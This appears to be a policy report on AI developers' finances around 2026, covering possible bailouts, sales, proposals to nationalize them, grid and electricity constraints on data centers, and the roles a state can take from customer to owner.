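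A developer that loses investor funding is likely to break even if it earns high margins and its rivals are also short of money, since customers might otherwise leave for a better model. Anthropic, whose operating result was close to zero in 2026, could do so fairly easily. OpenAI would struggle. It expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, or $8.75 billion in an average quarter, so a quarterly loss of $13.5 billion implies quarterly costs of roughly $22 billion. It would have to cut those costs by about 60% to break even at that revenue. If revenue reached the $105 billion OpenAI forecasts for 2027, it would make a profit at the same costs.

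Long-term contracts make spending cuts harder because a developer still has to pay for chips it leaves idle, though it could rent them out. Spending was already slowing a little in the autumn, when several large technology companies reported or forecast capital expenditure below analysts' estimates, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

### Sale to a richer company

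Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the obvious buyers for a weakened developer, because they already sell computing power to the leading developers and own stakes in them. Buying Anthropic, for instance, might cost Google less than losing a customer that has promised it more than $110 billion. A sale is most likely if one developer fails while the rest of the industry is healthy. If AI shares collapsed across the industry, the three companies might also have less money to spend.

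Private buyers took over many of the networks left by the telecommunications bust after 2000. Companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that took years to arrive. Global Crossing owed about $12 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Tyco spent around $3 billion on an undersea network and sold it to the Indian company VSNL for $130 million. WorldCom, which had about $41 billion of debt, kept its network running through what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its creditors swapped most of their claims for shares in the reorganised company, MCI, which Verizon bought in 2006 for about $8.5 billion. The US government took no stake in any of these companies, although WorldCom carried traffic for federal agencies.

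A low price can make a failed investment profitable for its next owner. If a $38 billion data center lasts five years and its first owner requires a 10% return, that owner needs $11.4 billion of revenue in the first year, before running costs. A buyer who paid $10 billion for it would need only $3 billion. Private investors could therefore return soon after a crash, without public money, because earlier investors' losses would have lowered the cost of staying in business.

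American antitrust law could prevent some of these sales. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and Google would combine two of the four leading developers if it bought OpenAI. The Supreme Court allows an exception only for a company that is about to fail, has little prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy and has no other willing buyer. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would struggle to show that it could not reorganise. Amazon would probably face fewer objections than Google, since its own models are not among the leaders. A company can also hire a developer's staff and license its technology, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI, though regulators may still investigate such deals.

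Foreign buyers also face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that examines purchases that could threaten national security. The president can block these purchases. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong company, planned to buy Global Crossing together with the Singaporean firm, but withdrew in 2003 when the committee extended its review. Its partner took the whole stake after agreeing to security conditions. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading OpenAI's funding round in November 2026, so the same law could matter if OpenAI's need for money became more urgent, though blocking a buyer would not commit the government to buying the stake itself.

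### A temporary rescue

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG up to $85 billion in return for nearly 80% of the company. AIG had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage investments, so its failure would have hurt the banks too. The next year the Treasury paid for quick bankruptcies at General Motors and Chrysler to protect their workers and suppliers.

| Company | Public money committed | Largest government stake | Government sold out | Result for the government |
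|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | $182 billion | 92% | December 2012 | gain of about $23 billion |
| General Motors | $50 billion | 61% | December 2013 | loss of about $11 billion |
| Chrysler | $12.5 billion | about 10% | July 2011 | loss of about $1.3 billion |

The government planned from the start to sell these shares, but as SAN points out, it has set no date for selling the ones it bought in Intel and the mining company MP Materials in 2025. The Obama administration forced out General Motors' chief executive and chose new directors, but left the design and sale of cars to the managers. A state could similarly own most of an AI developer for four years and have little influence over its research.

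Rescues like these make sense when a company would be profitable without its old debts, private lenders are too frightened to help it, and there is a reason to treat its failure as a public problem.

Governments can also help struggling companies without giving them money. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a covert bailout is already under way, drawing on law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt and covert bailouts. Their examples include looser rules for data center debt and a White House proposal to limit companies' liability for cyberattacks. Whether these measures count as a bailout is debatable, since an administration that dislikes regulation might have adopted them anyway. If they do, they are evidence against the forecast, because the companies get help without the state gaining control over them.

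### Schneier and Sanders's public laboratories

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026 by security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, makes the fullest case for lasting public ownership. They argue that investors may decide the two companies will never earn a return, because frontier models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months, and are so alike that competition depresses prices. Business customers are also learning to use fewer tokens, and open and Chinese competitors give similar models away. Schneier and Sanders expect that the companies would collapse if investors reached that conclusion. They argue that the government should then take them over, because the companies' staff and products would still be useful to the public.

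Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. A public agency similar to the national laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight. The data centers would become utilities, like water or electricity companies, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what they could charge. Executives and investors would get no generous exit payments, and researchers would be paid like civil servants.

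The autumn share sales count against the argument's financial premises, at least for now. Anthropic's stock-market listing was the largest on record, and its shares were worth more two weeks later. Its estimated margins are also hard to reconcile with the view that leading models are interchangeable. OpenAI's large losses and smaller funding round fit the argument better. Schneier and Sanders expected the companies to try to go public before any collapse, so one successful listing cannot refute them. A fall in Anthropic's revenue or margins would be much better evidence for their view than a fall in its share price.

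The weakest step in the argument is that a company would collapse if investors rejected it. The company could slow its research, or keep its services running through bankruptcy, as WorldCom did. Lasting public ownership is more plausible when a service cannot cover its costs under any private owner but voters want to keep it. Congress created Amtrak, the national passenger railway, because private railways were losing money on passenger trains, and it is still under federal control more than fifty years later. AI developers would be in the same position only if customers would not pay even the cost of serving them.

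The proposal would also be expensive. OpenAI's implied costs of about $22 billion a quarter come to nearly $90 billion a year. By Schneier and Sanders's count, Congress spends $200 billion on all research and development. Revenue from customers would cover part of the cost, and Schneier and Sanders want to spend less on training. They would base the size of training runs on the cost and benefit to the public, and give up the goal of replacing humans with artificial general intelligence. This part of the plan matters most for the forecast of a state-backed race, because the state would own two developers and use its control to leave the race.

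President Trump has ruled out nationalizing the leading AI developers but is open to buying stakes in them, according to Sen in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia*.

### The case for letting developers fail

Opponents of a rescue come from both parties. Two Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, introduced a House resolution in October 2026 that calls for failed AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, without emergency loans or new public capital, and for federal help to go to workers, pensioners and people who lose their jobs. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) gives the main reason: in 2008 the government rescued banks while ten million homeowners lost their houses. Casar also argues that investors who expect a rescue make more reckless bets. Supporters of the resolution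 add that the public has already paid for the boom through higher electricity bills.

On the right, Horowitz argues in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that competition with China does not make every financing problem a national emergency, and that companies that borrowed too much or misjudged demand should bear the loss. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, worries that a government that owns part of one company and regulates all its competitors has a reason to favour that company.

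These arguments are strong against saving shareholders but weaker against saving the organisation. Bankruptcy usually wipes out shareholders while the business goes on, so a government could buy a developer's models out of bankruptcy and hire its staff without rewarding anyone who had bet on its success. Schneier and Sanders would probably accept this. They would find it harder to answer the objection that a private buyer might outbid the government.

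### Chips and staff in a bankruptcy

Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, so buyers after 2000 could leave much of it unused until traffic caught up. Chips lose value much faster. At the rate of decline in the study by Cottier and colleagues, $20 billion of chips would be worth about $10.4 billion after two years, roughly the time Global Crossing and WorldCom each spent in bankruptcy. Creditors would want to sell or rent out the chips within weeks. If compute were as scarce as it was in late 2026, they would probably find takers, though at lower prices if a large developer had just stopped buying. Buildings and grid connections, like the cables, last longer than chips.

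Staff can leave even faster. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Unlike a car factory, a research team may not stay in place while its ownership is settled. General Motors came out of bankruptcy in 40 days because the Treasury financed the process, and a rescue of an AI developer would need to be about as quick. Researchers would be difficult to keep on civil service pay, because the general federal scale stops a little under $200,000 a year. The US government could avoid this by hiring a contractor to run the laboratory, as it does for most of its nuclear weapons research.

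If AI financing collapsed, the result would probably look more like the telecommunications bust of the early 2000s than the 2008 financial crisis. New owners would buy data centers at low prices, and researchers would move to companies that could still pay them. It would look more like 2008 if several developers failed together and lenders stopped funding everyone else.

### Why a state might still step in

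Losses could spread because suppliers, lenders and developers depend on each other. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of fourteen deals since 2023, which combined about $300 billion of equity investment with $650 billion of debt and relied on $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. Nvidia lists up to $118 billion of guarantees in its accounts. AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026) reports that a group of financial firms has also arranged a $63 billion vehicle to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. The vehicle's lenders would suffer if Anthropic stopped paying.

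Lenders already consider some of these companies risky. In November it cost about $13.14 a year to insure $100 of debt owed by CoreWeave, a data center company. If lenders recovered $40 of every $100 after a default, insurers would lose $60, so they would break even at a yearly default probability of

13.14 ÷ 60 ≈ 22%.

The true probability is probably lower, because insurers also charge for taking the risk. Private credit funds hold much of the industry's debt, and their investors usually cannot withdraw all their money at once, whereas a bank's depositors can. That makes a panic less likely than in 2008, unless banks turn out to have lent the funds a lot of money.

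A government would also have reason to intervene if its armed forces relied on a developer's models. But the military could keep its access without state ownership by buying a copy of the model and running it on its own computers. It would still need the developer's staff to build the next one.

Fear of foreign competitors may be a stronger motive, because CFIUS can stop a foreign company from buying a developer but not from hiring its people. Trump said he had pushed for Jensen Huang's return as head of Nvidia partly because he feared that a Chinese company would hire him, according to NDTV Profit's *US To Take Stake In Nvidia*. Nvidia was not short of money, and the intervention cost taxpayers nothing. The episode shows that Trump will pressure a private company to prevent a loss to China, but it gives little indication of whether he would spend tens of billions of dollars to do so.

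Paying would also be legally difficult. After the AIG rescue, Congress barred the Federal Reserve from lending to a single failing company, so any emergency programme must now be open to at least five borrowers, all of them solvent. The Trump administration has taken stakes in 41 companies without asking Congress, but a February 2026 count put their total cost at about $10 billion, most of it for Intel (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). That is less than OpenAI's operating loss in one quarter. A rescue on the scale of AIG's would almost certainly need new legislation, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leading voices on the issue have promised to refuse.

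Such promises may not survive a crash. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue fund for the banks. American shares fell almost 9% that day, and the House approved the fund four days later. In December the Senate blocked a bill to help the carmakers, and President George W. Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler money from the bank fund.

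## Electricity, grid connections and permits

The need for electricity gives states a say in AI development even while private money is plentiful. Investors can commit billions of dollars to a data center within weeks, but the building also needs a site, an air permit and usually a grid connection, all of which depend on public authorities. Governments can also fund a rescue within days, as Congress did in 2008, but no legislature could produce a gigawatt of electricity that quickly.

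When a data center gets electricity matters more than the price it pays. Energy made up only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, but chips lose value while they sit idle. The investment firm Brookfield plans a $100 billion data center campus in Kentucky and expects to spend 70% of the money on servers, chips and other equipment, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). If $70 billion of equipment sat idle for six months without power, it would lose about 15% of its value at the rate of decline in the Cottier study, or more than $10 billion. Companies reduce this risk by ordering chips late, but they still lose sales if they start late. A company facing such losses will accept quite demanding conditions for an early connection.

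### How much power AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centers together used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an IEA report, projects about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. The increase equals the annual use of about 53 one-gigawatt sites running at full power, at 8.76 terawatt-hours each. The IEA expects the consumption of AI-focused data centers to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year, after growth of 50% in 2025. It thinks shortages of equipment and grid capacity have made faster growth less likely in the next few years, but that demand could turn out higher after 2030.

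The United States and China account for 80% of the projected growth in data center electricity use to 2030, according to Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*. American data centers would use 425 terawatt-hours in 2030, 130% more than in 2024, and would account for almost half of the growth in national electricity demand. That demand had stagnated for two decades, but the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* now forecasts that it will rise by close to 2% a year.

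The AI data center with the most power capacity in November 2026 was Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, which has more computing capacity than New Carlisle, came next at 946 megawatts, followed by OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads typically add a fifth at a hyperscaler's site, so New Carlisle may need about 1,240 megawatts. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

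### Connecting a one-gigawatt site

A developer connecting a gigawatt to an American grid must complete six steps, some of them at the same time. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power. States regulate sales to final customers and usually decide where power lines and plants may go. The waits in the table vary widely by location, and those for zoning, studies and cost decisions are rough estimates.

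| Step | Who decides | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Site and zoning | county or city | a few months to more than a year |
| Air permit | usually the state environmental agency | up to a year for a large source of pollution |
| Interconnection study | local utility and regional grid operator | months once it starts |
| Queue | grid operator, under rules that regulators approve | up to several years |
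| Transmission upgrade | state commission approves the route, utility builds | four to eight years for a new line |
| Cost allocation | FERC for transmission, state commission for customers' bills | months to a year, often during other steps |

Zoning comes first because a developer needs a site to connect to the grid. County boards, whose members answer to local voters, can require public hearings, limit noise or refuse to rezone farmland. The developer also needs an air permit for the site's backup generators, which burn diesel or gas, and for any power plant it builds for itself. States issue most of these permits under the federal Clean Air Act, which gives them a year to decide on a complete application for a large new source of pollution.

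In the interconnection study, engineers simulate the grid with the new customer connected and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another fails. AI sites are difficult to accommodate because their servers' load can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. At a one-gigawatt site, that could be a change of 500 megawatts, about the output of a mid-sized gas plant.

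The queue causes trouble because the studies depend on each other. If a line has 1.5 gigawatts to spare and two developers each ask for one gigawatt, the first can connect at once but the second has to wait for a new line. If the first then drops out, the second no longer needs the new line, and the engineers have to redo its study. Many projects drop out because a developer can apply in several places and build in only one. Texas regulators have proposed that projects of 75 megawatts or more should get back only 20% of the remaining deposit if they withdraw, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). If the remaining deposit were $50,000 per megawatt, a one-gigawatt project that withdrew would lose $40 million. That might deter speculators, but it is a small sum for a company planning to spend $38 billion.

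Transmission is the slowest step. The IEA reports that new lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and estimates that about 20% of planned data center projects risk delays unless grids improve. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's notes on the agency's 2026 analysis, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A site that needs a new line could therefore be finished years before the line is.

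Regulators decide how to allocate the cost of grid upgrades, which can determine whether a new data center raises or lowers other customers' bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 20 terawatt-hours, so grid costs add 5 cents to each kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt data center running at 80% of capacity buys another 7 terawatt-hours. If grid spending stays the same, the charge falls to 3.7 cents for everyone. But if connecting the data center adds $500 million a year to grid costs and all customers share the bill, the charge rises to 5.6 cents.

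### The federal order and federal land

The US government has mostly tried to speed up data center construction. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and the factories and power equipment they depend on. It directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews, revise pollution rules that slow these projects and open federal land to them. It also told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output.

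Under the order, federal aid below half of a project's cost is presumed not to amount to substantial federal control, which can spare the project a full environmental review. An administration that wants fast construction therefore has a reason to keep its share and influence small. The order cannot overrule a county's zoning board or move a project up a grid operator's queue.

Its land offer built on a plan the Department of Energy began in April 2025, when it named 16 of its own sites as possible locations. By late August 2026 the department had narrowed its efforts, but the remaining sites had very large projects attached to them.

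| Site | Planned data center | Planned power supply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 gigawatts | 9.2 gigawatts of gas | partnership announced in March 2026 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts of gas, plus batteries | developer chosen in July 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 gigawatt | about 2 gigawatts, first gas and later nuclear | lease negotiations |
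| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | not settled | not settled | proposals turned down for now |

Private companies are to pay the whole $100 billion at Paducah, according to Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*. At Portsmouth, by contrast, the power plants depend on $33.3 billion of Japanese funding under a trade agreement between the US and Japan, and the energy arm of the Japanese company SoftBank has committed $4.2 billion for transmission. The announced ten gigawatts is about ten times the size of the largest site operating today and would cost $380 billion at Epoch AI's typical cost per gigawatt, so it may be a poor guide to what the partners will build.

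The government has chosen the contractor Amentum only to negotiate at Savannah River, and the choice is not a final lease, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. The only reason the Energy Department gave for turning down the Oak Ridge proposals was that it wanted to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

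Officials present these projects as part of a contest between nations. WKMS's *$100B data center, gas-fired power plant to be developed around Paducah* (2026) reports Congressman Andy Barr saying that the Paducah site, where the government once enriched uranium, had helped win the Cold War and would now help beat China in AI. But Brookfield will run the campus, and in July it was still looking for tenants. The government supplies the land and chooses the developer, but nothing in the announcement lets it decide which models the tenants train.

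### Federal regulators and the grid

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called in 2025 for faster grid connections for data centers. FERC responded in June 2026 by ordering the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. The orders set a 60-day deadline and defined large customers as those with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). The aim was to answer connection requests within 90 days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*. In exchange, data centers would pay for the grid upgrades they need, and operators could require them to bring their own power or use less when the grid is under strain.

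FERC's orders fell short of what the administration wanted because they set no single national rule, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that David LaCerte of FERC warned that the agency would dictate solutions if grid operators failed to find them.

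The first big test was a proposal from PJM, the largest American grid operator, which covers 13 states and 67 million customers and has drawn heavy criticism for slow connections and rising bills. PJM proposed to cut power to large customers at certain times unless they brought matching new generation. On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The decision showed that FERC, though under pressure to move quickly, still had to respect the legal limits on what it and a grid operator could impose.

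### The Texas pause

In Texas, by contrast, Governor Greg Abbott on 3 August 2026 ordered state regulators and ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, to audit every data center waiting for a connection (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT could not approve any more until the audit was complete. The queue held more than 1,800 projects requesting 474 gigawatts, far above the grid's peak demand. Data centers made up about 90% of that, or roughly 427 gigawatts. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to add the equivalent of about 53 gigawatts of constant demand by 2030, so most of the Texas queue was probably speculative.

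The order covered data centers of any size or type, including those for cryptocurrency mining and ordinary cloud storage. It excluded the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region and projects that would run entirely on their own power. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, water and power use, and plans to limit noise and traffic. ERCOT also stopped the first of its new group studies of large projects. The delay was narrower than the headlines suggested. Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* that ERCOT had planned some audits before the order.

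Abbott widened the pause in September, when he asked the state's environmental agency not to approve any data center permits until the audit was over. This could have affected projects with their own gas turbines, which the August order had left out. The agency resumed its normal reviews in November, after ERCOT finished the audit, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The agency then appears to have given SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion data center before ERCOT published its findings.

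The pause lasted about three and a half months, which is short compared with the wait for a new power line, but it gave the state better information. Before the order, only 28 of 377 data center companies had answered a state survey about their use of water and power, as Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. By early November, when a company could lose its connection for refusing to answer, 93% had replied to ERCOT's questions.

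Another pause may follow. Abbott, who had earlier welcomed the industry, lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules. She takes office in January 2027.

### Local opposition

Residents near a data center bear the noise, the water use and perhaps higher bills, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. The Department of Energy expects 600 permanent jobs at Paducah (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026), or one for every $167 million invested. The 8,000 construction jobs are a better argument for the project, but they last only until construction ends.

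At Paducah, Protect McCracken County has questioned the lack of an independent study of the effects on a river that supplies drinking water to five million people downstream. A lawyer at the Kentucky Resources Council wants assurances that ordinary customers will not subsidise the power plant and the new lines. In Tennessee, the two counties around Oak Ridge are imposing two-year bans, but the city has its own zoning rules. Jacobs mentions a statewide moratorium in New York that is broader than the Texas pause.

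This opposition comes from more than one party and does not depend on views about AI. A voter who is not worried about automation can still object to a gas plant next to her house. The opposition can therefore delay AI development where safety arguments have failed, but it may disappear if a company offers to pay more of the bill or builds somewhere else.

### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid much of the queue by building its own power plant next to the data center. American companies have about 47 gigawatts of on-site gas projects in the pipeline, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). *The IEA Weighs in* gives a total of 70 gigawatts for proposed on-site capacity of all kinds, nearly all of it in the United States, with only 5.6 gigawatts under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030.

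Reliable on-site power is expensive because the plant needs spare capacity for when a turbine breaks down or needs maintenance. The IEA calculates that a data center would need generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand, so a one-gigawatt site would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts. The Savannah River plan includes about two gigawatts of capacity. Gas turbines are also in short supply, so a private plant may not be ready before a grid connection, and most data center operators would still prefer the grid.

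A developer that generates its own power still needs approval from public authorities. A gas plant needs a much larger air permit than a few backup generators, and often a new pipeline. xAI ran gas turbines at its first Memphis data center before it had an air permit, arguing that they were temporary. The county health department later granted a permit for 15 turbines. The campus at Paducah will have a dedicated power plant, but state utility regulators must still approve the agreement to serve it. If the site keeps a grid connection for emergencies, its regulators must also decide how much the connection costs. FERC has told PJM to offer new services to data centers that sit beside power plants and can limit what they take from the grid, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

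### China's power supply

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts of capacity, several times the American figure. Most of that was solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than gas or nuclear plants. Chinese data centers run mainly on coal, and planners expect coal and renewables to meet the growth in the centers' demand to 2030, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, a repost of reporting on the IEA's 2025 analysis.

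The larger difference is who makes the decisions. State-owned companies run nearly all of China's grid, and central planners set targets for power plants, long-distance lines and data centers together. In 2022 they began a program called East Data, West Computing, choosing eight hub regions, and they have encouraged companies to put data centers in western provinces with cheap power. Local governments still compete for projects and can make mistakes. In 2025 the press reported that many new data centers stood largely idle, partly because officials had built them before there were customers.

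Because China has abundant power, electricity constrains AI less there than in the United States. Abundant power also helps Chinese developers work around their shortage of advanced chips, since Huawei can link together more of its weaker chips if the site can supply the extra electricity. It cannot remove the shortage, which comes from American export controls and China's limited ability to manufacture advanced chips. The need for electricity did not bring the Chinese state into AI, because the state already controlled the grid.

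### What control over power gives a state

The forecast of a state-backed race assumes that governments will gain control over developers by paying them. Governments can also gain some control through electricity, for almost nothing. Texas made companies disclose their owners and tax breaks as a condition of connecting to the grid, and FERC's orders would make data centers pay for grid upgrades. So far the conditions have covered water, bills, noise and ownership, but not what a company trains or how fast. Governments also lose most of this leverage once a site is running.

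Restricting electricity is a blunt way to influence frontier AI. A pause on grid connections stops bitcoin mines as well as training clusters, and a developer can move its next project to another state. A pause also favours companies that already have large sites. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 would keep running while newcomers waited, so a new moratorium might do more to keep the number of frontier developers small than to slow the leaders.

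The evidence so far suggests that electricity constraints make a race among national governments slightly less likely, at least on the American side. Federal officials cite competition with China, but they mostly offer land and faster permits, which help private companies keep racing each other. Governors, county boards and utility commissions can obstruct that race but have no reason to run it. A national project would face the same obstacles, though fewer of them if the federal government built on its own land with its own power plant.

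A severe enough shortage could reverse this judgement. If Washington had to ration power among developers, its choices would largely determine which of them stayed at the frontier. The 2025 order already allows four cabinet secretaries to add any data center or related project they choose to the list that qualifies for federal help. Congress could go further and let FERC override the states, and companies would have more reason to ask for this if Hinojosa's moratorium went ahead.

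## Degrees of state involvement, from customer to owner

A state can supply a frontier AI developer with land, permits and grid connections, buy its products, lend it money, own some of its shares, veto some of its decisions, direct it by law, or own and run it outright. The American deals of 2025 and 2026 give little support to the assumption, behind the forecast of a state-backed race, that state funding brings state control. The US government gained more say over U.S. Steel without paying anything than it did over Intel for $8.9 billion.

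### Seven roles

The table puts the roles in rough order of how much they let a state decide.

| Role | What the state pays | What it can decide | What it learns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | the price of the product | what it buys and on what terms | how the product performs in its own work | Pentagon contracts with AI developers, 2025 |
| Supplier of inputs | land, power or permits, often little cash | who gets the input and on what conditions | what applicants have to disclose | land grants to railways, 1862 |
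| Lender or guarantor | the loan, or nothing unless the borrower defaults | the terms of the loan | the borrower's finances | guaranteed loan to Solyndra, 2009 |
| Minority shareholder | the price of the shares | how to cast its votes, if it has any | usually what other shareholders learn | Intel, 2025 |
| Holder of a veto | often nothing | whether certain decisions go ahead | plans that need its consent | U.S. Steel, 2025 |
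| Director by legal compulsion | a contract price, or nothing | whatever the law covers | whatever the law makes companies report | General Motors, 2020 |
| Owner and operator | all costs that customers don't cover | everything, including pace and purpose | everything the managers know | Tennessee Valley Authority, since 1933 |

A state often holds several roles at once, and it can use its power in one to obtain another. An agency that owes a company a grant can withhold the payment until the company hands over shares. A government can also ask for a veto over company decisions in return for approving a merger.

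### Soft nationalization

Soft nationalization is growing state control through contracts, rules and legal powers, without a change of ownership. The argument for expecting it in the United States is that officials will want more say over AI as models become more useful to armies and hackers, but a full takeover would be slow, expensive and open to legal challenge. Google, for example, builds its models into its search engine and office software, so the government could not easily take the AI laboratory and leave the rest. Many American policymakers also credit private competition for the country's lead in AI.

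On this view, officials respond to each new worry with a limited measure. They might start by requiring reports on large training runs, then station inspectors inside the companies, and later require security clearances for researchers or advance approval for large runs. Ownership would be a last resort. State control would grow with officials' concerns, regardless of what training cost developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already works somewhat like this. Its inspectors, stationed at every operating American nuclear plant, learn far more than a shareholder would, and it charges the plants' owners fees that cover most of its budget.

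The term "nationalization" becomes less useful when it covers every kind of state involvement, as it does in Kalash's broad definition. Drug companies need a regulator's approval for each new medicine, but nobody calls them nationalized. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "soft" nationalization for equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. That leaves out licensing of every large training run, which would give a government far more influence on the race than owning a few non-voting shares. A better test is whether the state can change what a company does against its owners' wishes.

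### The Pentagon as customer

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI for prototype AI tools. In July it signed contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million. Actual payments may be much lower.

The developers did not need this money. The full $200 million, if the Pentagon had paid it within a year, would have added about 1.5% to OpenAI's 2025 revenue and a little over 4% to Anthropic's. It would have covered less than two days of Anthropic's compute bill at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1, which suggests that they wanted the government as a user, and as a reference for other customers, more than they wanted its payments.

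The contracts let the Pentagon choose which tools to order and see how the models perform on its own tasks, but not decide what a developer trains next. A customer can threaten to leave, and the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 over limits on military use, but the threat is weak when a developer would lose only a few percent of its revenue.

The government would have more power over a developer if it were a much larger customer. Lockheed Martin makes nearly three-quarters of its sales to the US government, and it develops most of its aircraft to the Pentagon's requirements even though private shareholders own it. To supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, the government would have to spend about $17 billion a year, or 85 times the ceiling of the 2025 contract. The state could steer a leading developer through its purchases only if commercial demand collapsed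 or military demand grew enormously.

### Land, loans and guarantees

In the nineteenth century, the US government gave the transcontinental railway a great deal of land and financing, but it controlled only what it had written into the terms. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862 gave companies alternating one-mile sections of land along their track, and the railway raised the value of the land the companies then sold. The government also made low-interest loans for 30 years, and the companies issued their own bonds against the same assets, according to Brookings. In return, the government got low rates for its own freight and passengers. It did not ask for fair rates for anyone else, and farmers in towns with a single line paid as much as the railway could charge.

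A loan guarantee, or backstop, is a promise to repay the lenders if the borrower cannot. Suppose a company borrows $30 billion for a data center at 8.5% interest, and a federal guarantee would cut the rate to 4.5%. The company saves $1.2 billion a year. If it has a 4% chance of defaulting each year, and the lenders would recover 40% of their money, the expected cost to taxpayers is

4% × 60% × $30 billion = $0.72 billion a year.

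The government pays nothing in most years and $18 billion in the year the company fails. It doesn't share in the profits if the company succeeds. The Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar company Solyndra and lost most of the money when Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. It also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan early, with interest, in 2013. Tesla's shareholders kept nearly all the gains that followed. Many of those who want the state to take shares in return for its support are trying to correct this imbalance.

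OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a guarantee of this kind at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025. She said that banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments could help finance AI chips, and mentioned a federal backstop, a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". Critics attacked the remark online, and within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Her revised point was that American strength in technology depended on building industrial capacity, with the private sector and the government each playing a part.

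The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though he said it had discussed guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

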